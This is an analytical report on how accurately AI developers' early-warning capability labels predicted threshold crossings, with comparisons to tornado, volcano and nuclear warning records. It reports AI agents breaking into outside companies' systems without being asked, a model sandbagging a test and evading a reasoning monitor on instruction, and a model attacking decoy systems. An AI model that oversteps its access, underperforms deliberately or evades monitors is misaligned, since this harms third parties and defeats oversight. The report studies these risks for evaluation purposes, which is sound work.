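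The alert remained in place for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August and Gemini 3 Pro in November. It was based on practice exercises that each tested a single skill attackers need, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest exercises, up from 6 for the 2.5 models. Google counted an exercise as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts concluded that it could probably have solved them properly.

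Google had expected these exercises to become too easy, so it worked with an outside company to build 13 harder ones. These simulate whole attacks, in which the model has to explore a network and break in more than once. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google treated this as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

Replacing a test that is no longer useful is sensible, but it makes it hard to judge whether the alert was right. The deciding test was not part of the earlier assessments, and Google called its results preliminary and gave few details. The score of 0 out of 13 also does not settle whether the model reached the CCL. It shows only that the model could not carry out a whole attack alone, while the CCL concerns how much a model helps attackers. A model that can do eleven of twelve difficult steps could save a skilled attacker a lot of work. Google's experts may have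 taken this into account, since they use the exercises to estimate how far a model would cut an attacker's costs.

*Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. All four alerts came from Google and concerned successive Gemini models, so they are not independent warnings. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold, a more capable successor was almost certain to pass it too, unless Google moved the threshold.

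### A new definition between the warning and the verdict

Google issued its first label about weapons on 1 August 2025. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it wrote that the model gave uplift in some stages of some routes to harm, and that Google needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL. By November, Google had reported that it was at first unable to rule this out, but that later analysis confirmed the CCL "was not met". The report did not include that analysis.

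Between the two statements, Google replaced version 2 of its framework with version 3 and reworded the threshold.

| | Version 2 (February 2025) | Version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | A low-resourced actor | Low- to medium-resourced actors |
| With what | Dual-use scientific protocols | Google's reference scenarios |
| Effect | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass-casualty event | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

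The last row matters most. Version 2 is about what a person could do with the model, but expected harm also depends on how many people would try. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack each year, each has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. A model that doubles the chance of success adds 100 expected deaths a year. If only one group tries every ten years, the same model adds one expected death a year. The model increases attackers' ability equally in both cases, but the harm in the second might not be severe.

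Version 3 could therefore clear a model that version 2 would have flagged. It also covers better-resourced attackers, so it could flag a model that version 2 would have cleared. Google DeepMind (2025) said the change sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

Google did not renew the weapons alert for Gemini 3 Pro. It reported that the model did not reach the alert threshold under the new framework, which Google called better calibrated to real-world harm. Weaker biology knowledge does not explain the change, since Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA and about equally well on virology troubleshooting.

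One innocent explanation is that Google now had early results from the 2025 laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no significant uplift in the core tasks. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results were a good reason to worry less about high scores on written tests. But Google did not state which wording it had applied to Deep Think. The label was a false alarm in the ordinary sense if Google used the old wording, but if it used the new one, it judged the label by a different standard from the one in place when it issued the label. The table counts the label as a false alarm because Google stated without qualification that the CCL was not met.

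Google later also moved its threshold for stealth and situational awareness. In November 2025, version 3 listed it as a CCL. In April 2026, Google DeepMind gave nearly the same definition to a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), in the tier for less severe harm. A model that reaches this level now gets a milder label than it would have six months earlier.

### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the weapons CCL for biological information, and the stealth TCL. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes the passage from Google's safety report.

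The wording of the Argon statement is ambiguous. It combines a forecast with doubt about the model's current capabilities, and anyone who scores it later will have to choose between them. Read literally, it is weaker than "cannot rule out being at the CCL", a category Google had set up a year earlier, since it concerns only whether the model is close to the CCL. The table counts all three as "cannot rule out" findings.

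For cyberattacks, the finding came 16 months after the first alert. If Google eventually judges that Argon has reached the CCL, the alerts will have correctly signaled that its models were approaching that level, although the first two came more than a year too early.

For biology, there may have been no alert stage. Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold in November 2025 and could not rule out a problem with Argon eleven months later. Unless a model between the two triggered an alert, the safety buffer was too small to cover a year of progress.

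The stealth finding may never be confirmed or refuted. Google defines the level by what it cannot rule out, so the company is unsure whether Argon is near a point at which it would be unsure about human control. In its commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the definition notably vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. It also criticizes Google for not explaining the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm from weapons, which is the only difference between the TCL and the CCL in that area.

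The labels also reached the public only after outside use had begun. Google gave Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders on 30 September, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, and Argon's model card is dated 13 October. This is consistent with Google's rules, which allow it to skip the full assessment for low-risk releases to a few trusted testers.

thezvi observes that all the leading developers increasingly run a variety of tests and then form an overall judgement. In thezvi's view, this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that is only going through the motions. It also means that outsiders cannot recompute a verdict from the published scores.

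### A precaution that never ended

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching High capability in biology, the threshold for giving novices meaningful help with known severe threats. It began treating new models as High the following month, starting with ChatGPT agent.

Fifteen months later, OpenAI still had no firm finding. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it concluded from four tests that it should take the precaution of treating Astra as High, and added that further laboratory trials might change this conclusion. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches High.

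| Test | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model that refuses a question may know the answer. This is a cautious way to avoid underestimating a model, but it can make a model that refuses more look more dangerous even if it has learned no new biology. Astra passed the tacit-knowledge threshold only because it refused so many questions, and OpenAI attributes some of the apparent jumps in its scores mostly to safety training.

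OpenAI is thinking of retiring two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models may already score as high as those tests can measure. The scores therefore can't show whether the warning of June 2025 was right. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that models of that time did not greatly help novices, but it did not include Astra or cover a whole attack. Given these gaps, the label counts as neither a conversion nor a false alarm.

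Anthropic is also still unsure whether its label for Claude Opus 4 was warranted. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released the model with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, because it could not rule out that they were needed.

In October 2025, Anthropic determined that Opus 4 had not crossed a different threshold, the one for automated AI research. It published this finding in a trial report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work (Anthropic, 2025), along with a review by METR. No label had suggested that Opus 4 was close to this threshold, so the finding is not evidence for or against the accuracy of the warnings. The review shows that a developer can have an outside organisation check its reasoning, which would be more useful when it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold.

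### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's cyber warnings had clearer outcomes. In December 2025, the company warned that its coming models could reach High in cybersecurity. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. In August, it described its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at High, a firmer claim than saying it treated them as High as a precaution. The warning therefore came true after either two months or eight, depending on whether the February release or the August statement counts.

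Astra was the second model to go from a warning to a threshold finding. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. That date is a day earlier than the one Rediff gave, and it puts the announcement 25 days after the first notice. OpenAI repeated the finding in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model on 3 September.

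The Critical threshold concerns attacks on hardened real-world systems, and the benchmark results are only indirect evidence of that ability. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the supplied flaw and instead used another from memory.

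OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Another new test had 22 programs, mostly for reading particular file formats, that were inspired by ones in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown.

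The most direct evidence came from long trials on real products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, along with ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety but not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, in a hardened configuration, Astra got from an ordinary account to full control in less than 12 hours.

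Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most challenges of medium difficulty and above remained unsolved.

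Irregular's result is hard to reconcile with a threshold that refers to hardened systems. OpenAI's own trials covered one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many". OpenAI arguably showed that Astra was close to Critical without proving that it had crossed the threshold. But tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, and Astra beat two well-defended products within two days each. The finding also committed OpenAI to stricter safeguards, so the company had less to gain from it than from clearing the model. The conversion is credible, although it depends on how OpenAI reads "many" and "hardened".

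Nobody could have named the deciding tests in advance, because OpenAI had retired its earlier tests for the High threshold after models reached the tests' ceiling. It built one of the replacements from flaws that became public between June and August.

### The conversion rate under different rules

Of the 12 labels in the table, two converted, three were false alarms and seven remain unresolved. The conversion rate depends heavily on how one counts the unresolved and repeated labels.

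| Rule | Converted | Counted | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, with unresolved ones counted as failures | 2 | 12 | 17% |
| Resolved labels only | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Resolved labels, with Google's cyber alerts counted once | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| The same, with OpenAI's precautionary High in biology counted as a conversion | 3 | 5 | 60% |

The first rule is unfair to developers because it treats the lack of a verdict as evidence that they were wrong. Argon's labels are less than two months old, so Google has had little time to settle them. The last rule is too lenient. It would treat a warning as confirmed whenever the developer adopted safeguards in response to it, so almost every label would count as correct. The third rule is the best, but it leaves only four cases. If they were a random sample, two successes in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to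 93%.

Google has yet to decide whether Argon has reached the cyber CCL. If it decides that Argon has, Argon's label and the alerts for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro will all convert, and the conversion rate among resolved labels will rise from 40% to 63%. If it decides that Argon is below the CCL, and no other Google model reaches it in time, the rate will fall to 25%.

Pooling the labels also hides a difference between companies. OpenAI issued both of the labels that became conversions, and Google issued all the false alarms. This doesn't show that OpenAI is better at forecasting. OpenAI announced its doubt about Astra when it already had the model and several days of test results, so it was judging an existing model. Google's alerts are meant to come before a dangerous model exists, and an early forecast will fail more often than a late one. Google's thresholds may also be harder to reach,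 since the companies word them differently.

The conversions came soon after the warnings. OpenAI's December notice came about two months before the first model it treated as High, and the Astra notice came 25 days before the verdict. Both intervals were shorter than the four months for building safeguards in the earlier examples.

### Crossings that no label preceded

A record of labels also has to include the dangerous abilities that developers failed to flag, but the table shows none. The only crossings in it that a developer has firmly confirmed are OpenAI's two in cybersecurity, and a label preceded both. This is weak evidence that developers miss little, because a developer confirms a crossing only after looking closely, and will usually have expressed doubt before then. If a developer never looks, the record will include neither a label nor a crossing.

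Before Astra, OpenAI rated its models High, and no label in the table indicated that the next one might be Critical. The company issued its warning only after testing that model. An alert in Google's sense would have had to come with an earlier model.

Google's November 2025 assessment of Gemini 3 Pro is a stricter check because it covered five areas and raised an alert only in cybersecurity. By October 2026, Google had doubts about Argon in cybersecurity, weapons and stealth. If Google eventually finds that Argon has reached the levels in all three areas, the assessment will have warned of only one of the three. Google could also find that Argon reached none of them, in which case it was right not to raise alerts for weapons and stealth.

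Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities become weaker evidence as models get better at hiding what they can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this on its own. In the same document, OpenAI ruled out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in biology or the High threshold in AI self-improvement. There is no sign that Astra held back on the tests for those thresholds.

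### The incidents of 2026

The break-ins of 2026 are the hardest cases to classify. During a hacking test in July, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on a model that OpenAI rated High. Nobody had asked them to attack an outside company.

In one sense, OpenAI's label had covered this incident. OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity since February, five months earlier, so it had already told the public that its models could contribute to serious attacks. Such a model breaking into a real company fits that description. The harm was also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the incident does not show that a model had crossed a threshold unnoticed.

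The incident might still mean that OpenAI had rated the model too low. An agent that devises its own attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal, meets one of the two definitions of Critical. Whether the incident qualifies depends on how well protected the systems were and how new the method was. OpenAI evidently did not think it qualified, because on 7 August, after the incident, it still described its models before Astra as High and not Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol's single success on the 22-program test also suggests that OpenAI's models of that generation were much less capable than Astra.

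None of the labels covered how a model would behave. A capability threshold describes what a model could do, and a developer can rate that correctly without knowing whether the model will do it unprompted. OpenAI's public warnings had mostly been about people misusing its models. After the incident, the company listed unauthorised action by the model as a second route to severe harm, both during development and after release.

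OpenAI could probably have found the problem before July with a suitable test. It later took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs, a rate that would have been hard to overlook. Astra never targeted them, although OpenAI cautions that a model with no failures in its tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

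OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The label's warning about capability was correct, but if that is right, the company had acted on it more fully for its customers' use of the model than for its own testing, where the break-in began.

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, used unexpectedly dangerous tactics to break into other companies' systems, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*. None of Anthropic's labels in the table concerns hacking, so these cases look more like misses than the Hugging Face incident does. But Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. This was in effect a warning, though it named no threshold. As with OpenAI, outsiders had reason to know that the models could break into systems, but no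 label warned them that the models might do so without being asked.

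## How to verify warnings, from fields with long records

Developers have settled only five of the twelve AI labels counted so far, too few to show what good performance looks like. Weather forecasters, volcanologists and nuclear regulators have compared their warnings with events for decades. Their figures give a rough idea of how often a useful warning can be wrong, and show how an agency can improve its score without improving its warnings.

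### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to slides by its director, Graham (2026). Each warning covers a specific area for a fixed time, typically about 30 minutes, and counts as correct if a tornado occurs in that area during that time. Staff check this using spotters' reports and surveys of storm damage, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, a page from the service's parent agency, NOAA.

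Forecasters call the share of warnings with no tornado the false alarm ratio. It equals 100% minus the conversion rate and differs from the false-alarm rate. The ratio averaged 69.4% from 2016 to 2020, according to *The Tornado Warning Mess* (Mike Smith Enterprises Blog, 2024), written by a critic of the National Weather Service. The blog is a weak source, but its figure fits the official goal of 71% or less. The service met this goal in 9 of 12 years, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Commerce Department's inspector general.

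About three in ten tornado warnings come true, and the National Weather Service treats this rate as acceptable. A similar rate for AI labels would not show that developers warn too readily. But a label that delays a model for months would need to be right more often than a tornado warning, which keeps people in a shelter for perhaps half an hour.

The service also misses many tornadoes. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) reports that in 2016, forecasters gave advance warning of 50% of tornadoes and warned of another 14% after they had formed. The official detection measure is the share of each tornado's minutes that a warning covered, averaged over all tornadoes. The service has not met its goal of 72% since fiscal year 2011. It does better on dangerous tornadoes. For many years after 2000, it gave advance warning of about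 90% of those rated 3 on the six-level damage scale, compared with 60% to 70% of the weakest. Weak tornadoes are so common that they dominate the average. An AI record that pooled High and Critical labels could hide a similar difference.

### Fewer false alarms without better forecasts

The false alarm ratio for tornado warnings fell in 2012, but so did the share of tornadoes with advance warning, from 70% in 2011 to 53% in 2013. Brooks and Correia think forecasters began to demand more evidence before issuing a warning, after calls for fewer false alarms following the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011.

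Signal detection theory separates a forecaster's skill from their caution. Each storm gives the forecaster some amount of evidence for a tornado. The evidence is stronger on average for storms that produce one, but the ranges of evidence for the two groups overlap. Skill is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Caution is the level of evidence at which the forecaster issues a warning. The table applies this model to 1,000 storms, 100 of which produce tornadoes, with the averages 1.25 standard deviations apart.

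| | Less evidence required | More evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Other storms with a warning | 211 of 900 | 95 of 900 |
| False alarm ratio | 75% | 66% |
| Conversion rate | 25% | 34% |

The forecaster is equally skilled in both columns. Brooks and Correia estimate that, at the service's level of performance at the time, lowering the false alarm ratio by one point also lowered detection by about two points. An AI developer could likewise raise its conversion rate from 25% to 34% by waiting longer before issuing labels, without improving its tests.

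Lead time is just as easy to misread. In October 2007 the service changed how it calculates this figure, but its public documents kept the old definition, the time between the warning and the tornado. The new calculation gives a lead time for every minute of the tornado and averages them. Bewley and colleagues describe a 16-minute tornado near Dallas for which the service didn't issue a warning until 7 minutes after touchdown. The lead time was zero under the old definition but 2.65 minutes under the new one, which averages 17 one-minute points. The first seven points score zero, and the other ten score 0 to 9. Across the country, the change made lead times look 12% longer.

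Both calculations also give tornadoes without any warning a lead time of zero. The official average rose for years because the service warned of more tornadoes, even though warnings came no earlier. From 1986 to 2011, the average lead time for tornadoes with advance warning was fairly steady at 18.8 minutes. An AI record should therefore report misses and lead times separately.

### Whether false alarms do harm

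In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. With other factors held constant, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. False alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in return for more detections, or by accepting fewer detections in return for fewer false alarms.

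*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found little evidence that residents of the southeastern United States stop responding to warnings after repeated false alarms. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and those who believed false alarms were common were *more* likely to take shelter.

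Simmons and Sutter's result deserves more weight because it concerns deaths and injuries, the outcomes that matter most. But areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that their statistical model left out, and the later study makes it less clear why false alarms would lead to more deaths. AI labels have too short a history for either kind of study, so any estimate of how much a false label would damage the credibility of the next one is a guess, even if a reasonable one.

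### Volcanic alert levels

Volcano observatories have fewer events to count, and their labels are vaguer. The US scale runs from Normal through Advisory and Watch to Warning. A Watch can mean that a volcano is growing more restless and is more likely to erupt, with no timeframe given, or that it is already erupting but poses little danger. A Watch can therefore be a forecast or a description, much like Google's October statement about Gemini 4 Argon.

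Winson, Costa, Newhall and Woo (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, started from eruptions between 1990 and 2013 and checked whether the alert level before each one had accurately reflected the hazard. It had for only 19% of all the eruptions and about 30% of the larger ones. Alert levels were also accurate more often for volcanoes with closed vents than for those with open vents, probably because pressure building under a closed vent produces longer and stronger signs.

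The 19% measures detection, so it shouldn't be compared with the 30% conversion rate for tornado warnings. It is also a harsh standard, because most alert scales do not explicitly forecast eruptions. But counting backwards would be useful for AI. For each capability that a developer confirms, an assessor would look up the label in force before the capability arrived. This would reveal cases in which the developer issued no label, which its own list of labels can't show.

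This is harder for AI because nobody observes the moment a model reaches the threshold. For Astra, a fair record would give the lead time as a range from zero to 25 days, the time between OpenAI's warning and its verdict.

### Near-misses at nuclear plants

Severe accidents at nuclear plants are so rare that regulators learn little from counting them. US commercial reactors have had one accident with serious core damage since 1970, at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to score events that could have led to such an accident.

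The score is the probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid while one of its two backup generators is broken. If the other generator fails to start 1 time in 50, and operators then fail 1 time in 20 to restore power soon enough, the score is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000. For a fault that lies undiscovered, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor's lid. There was no accident, but the Commission scored the fault at about 6 in 1,000.

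This method provides information even in years without a disaster. The regulator's staff calculate the score, so the plant's owner does not control it. An AI regulator could assess incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in the same way, by estimating how likely severe harm was once the agents had left their test environment.

Such an estimate would be much rougher for AI than for reactors. Reactor analysts know how often pumps and generators fail because thousands of them have run for decades. AI safeguards have no such record, and they may also fail together, since a model able to deceive one monitor can probably deceive a similar one. Multiplying their failure rates would then understate the danger. Near-miss scores would describe incidents, so they could supplement a record of capability labels but couldn't show whether any single label was right.

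### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Weather Service issues 100 tornado warnings about every twelve days on average. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together issued twelve labels in about a year and a half. At that rate they would need about twelve years to reach 100, and by then the early labels would describe systems that nobody uses.

A tornado in 1986 was the same kind of event as a tornado today, which lets Brooks and Correia compare 31 years of warnings. Threshold crossings by AI models don't repeat in this way. Once a developer's best model has crossed a threshold, its successors will nearly always be above it too, so each developer provides about one crossing per threshold. The next threshold concerns a different ability and usually needs different tests, so a good record on hacking labels may be a poor guide to labels about biology or AI research.

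Unlike tornado forecasters, AI developers can also change the outcome they forecast. A developer that issues a label may then slow its training, so that no model crosses the threshold within twelve months. The label would then count as a false alarm even if the forecast was sound. An assessor can allow for this only if the developer discloses what it did after the label.

Thresholds have also changed between an AI warning and the judgment of whether it was correct, as Google's weapons threshold did in 2025. Weather agencies change definitions too, but they keep records that let others redo the count. Brooks and Correia could apply a single definition to the whole period because the weather service had stored the start and end times of its warnings and tornadoes.

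Developers judge their own labels, just as the Weather Service checks its own warnings. But outsiders can check tornado warnings too, because a tornado leaves damage that anyone can inspect. In Canada, for example, Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* grades the official warnings from outside government. By contrast, an outsider who wants to check a finding about an unreleased AI model needs the developer's permission.

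### A procedure for AI labels

A developer can fix some of these problems when writing the label. It should state a claim, an outcome, a time limit and a probability, as in this invented example.

| Part of the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A forecast about any model from this developer |
| Outcome | Without human help, the model takes full control of at least 6 of 20 fully updated programs |
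| Test | Outside testers choose the programs after training ends and allow 48 hours for each |
| Time limit | Twelve months from the date of issue |
| Probability | 40% |
| Judge | A named government institute |

The outcome that a warning predicts should be a fixed level of performance. Howe, who forecast when small models would gain an ability, at first defined success as half of each model's best score. One odd score late in training broke this definition, so Howe replaced it with an absolute one. A label about a model "much more capable than its predecessor" would have the same weakness.

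The developer should then file the label with an outside body at once. Pistillo and Stix recommend that companies report precursor capabilities to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests reveal them, before release. The institutes would protect the information, and classify it if necessary. This would let a developer put a dated claim on record without publishing details that could help an attacker. Public documents often come too late for this purpose. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card, with the risk ratings, until that August.

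Once a label is filed, its alert threshold and outcome should not change. A developer may have good reasons to reword its framework, but it should judge open labels by the old wording and apply the new wording only to later ones. Howe recorded each rule publicly before running the models that would test it, but kept the record in Howe's own online archive. A developer has more at stake and should leave a copy with someone else. AI tests soon become too easy, so it is better to freeze a method for choosing tasks than a list of tasks. For example, a test specified as "twenty programs in their current versions" stays hard for longer than one that lists twenty named flaws.

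The developer also needs to run its warning test on models that lack the dangerous ability. Howe did this with small models built so that they could not acquire it. A frontier developer could use older models in which outside experts have tried hard and failed to elicit the ability, or train smaller models on data without the material needed to learn it. Some of these models should be good at the precursor, because a hacking alarm that stays silent for a model that can't program has been tested only on a very easy case. Howe also separates models that can never gain the ability from those that merely ran out of training time. An alarm about a model that ran out of time may be correct, since the model might have gained the ability with more training.

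With these models, the developer can cap the false-alarm rate before it issues any labels. Howe's cap was 5%. In the invented record of 100 assessments above, cutting the rate from 15% to 5% would leave about five false alarms instead of 14. With the same six conversions, the conversion rate would rise from 30% to about 57%. This improvement requires a better test. With the old one, the developer could meet the cap only by demanding more evidence, and it would miss more crossings, as the tornado forecasters did. The developer should therefore publish its misses as well as its false alarms.

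To be 95% confident that a test's true false-alarm rate is below a cap of 5%, a developer would need to run it on 59 models without the ability and get no false alarms. For a cap of 10%, it would need 29. Few developers could assemble 59 suitable large models, so a looser cap that they can check is probably more useful. Some tests will fail any sensible cap. For one group of simple networks, Howe found no rule that stayed within 5%, because the networks that could never gain the ability showed more signs of progress than the successful ones did before gaining it.

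An outside body should decide the outcome by a set date, with access to the model and the raw results. Barnett and Thiergart also propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests, where that is safe, and that independent experts review the justifications. Bewley and colleagues' evaluation of the Weather Service shows why raw data matter. They recalculated the service's figures for 2008 to 2022 and so could show that the published lead times did not match the public definition. The outside body should not depend on the developer for its income or for permission to publish. A government institute is the most obvious candidate, though not every country has one with enough staff to test the strongest models.

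If the evidence is still inconclusive at the deadline, the judge should publish the label as unresolved and explain what is missing. Readers can then calculate the lowest and highest possible conversion rates. Of the twelve labels issued so far, two converted and seven remain unresolved, so the eventual rate could range from 2 in 12 (17%) to 9 in 12 (75%). Excluding the unresolved labels to get a single figure rewards a developer that resolves its successes and leaves its doubtful cases open.

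### Scoring stated probabilities

A label that carries a probability can earn partial credit. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For *N* forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Here it is for three invented labels:

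| Label | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 80% | Converted | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Biology | 30% | Did not convert | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| AI research | 60% | Did not convert | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.163 |

A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. One who knew in advance that a third of the labels would convert, and gave each a probability of one third, would score 0.222. The developer beats both, but with only three labels this means little. If the hacking label had failed, its squared error would have been 0.64 and the developer's average 0.363, worse than always saying 50%.

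A developer gets its best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability it actually believes. Suppose it believes that a model has a 30% chance of crossing a threshold. Its expected score is 0.21 if it states 30%, 0.25 if it understates the chance as 10%, and 0.30 if it exaggerates to 60%. A plain conversion rate doesn't encourage honesty in this way, because a developer can keep the rate high by labelling only near-certain cases.

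"Cannot rule out" findings would gain the most from a stated probability. OpenAI's wording about Astra fits a 20% belief that the model had crossed the threshold as well as a 90% one. Once OpenAI had confirmed the crossing, a stated 20% would have received a Brier score of 0.64 and a stated 90% a score of 0.01, where lower is better. A series of these probabilities would show whether a developer's doubts are informative, which words alone can't do. This holds even though the probabilities are subjective and developers may object that they give a false impression of precision.

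### How much ten cases can show

If a developer follows the whole procedure and 3 of its 10 labels convert, the conversion rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A true rate of 7% would produce three or more conversions about one time in forty, and a true rate of 65% would produce three or fewer about as often. The interval narrows slowly as the number of labels grows.

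| Conversions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 9 of 30 | 15% to 49% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

These intervals assume that the labels are independent, but some are not, such as Google's four cyber alerts. If a set of ten labels includes such repeats, the uncertainty is greater than the table shows. Combining several developers' labels would give a larger sample, but only if the labels used the same outcome and time limit.

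Ten independent labels are still enough to distinguish between conversion rates that are far apart. If a developer's true conversion rate is either 30% or 60%, and an assessor guesses 60% whenever at least five of the ten convert, the guess will be right about 84% of the time. The assessor would need roughly 90 labels to tell 30% from 40% with similar confidence.

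## What developers and governments did after a label

Developers have to respond to a label long before anyone can determine whether it was correct. Most wrote rules for this in advance, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) divides these rules into two steps. The first is to check whether a model has passed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer uses an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether the added safeguards are good enough for release or further training. An early-warning label usually comes before a model reaches the capability threshold, and companies differ widely in what they promise to do at that stage.

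### What company rules require

Under Google DeepMind's framework, an alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but the company may instead just move the alert threshold if the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable. For models that reach the cyber or weapons CCL, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, so it can keep training them and using them internally without those safeguards. For the CCLs in AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further training. It always wants adequate protection against theft of the model's weights.

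Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. A model at High needs stronger security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must also "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

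Anthropic once had the firmest rule. The May 2025 version of its policy described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, although GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that it did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic said it made the change because a company that pauses alone may let developers with weaker protections set the pace. It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The person who led the revision wrote in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

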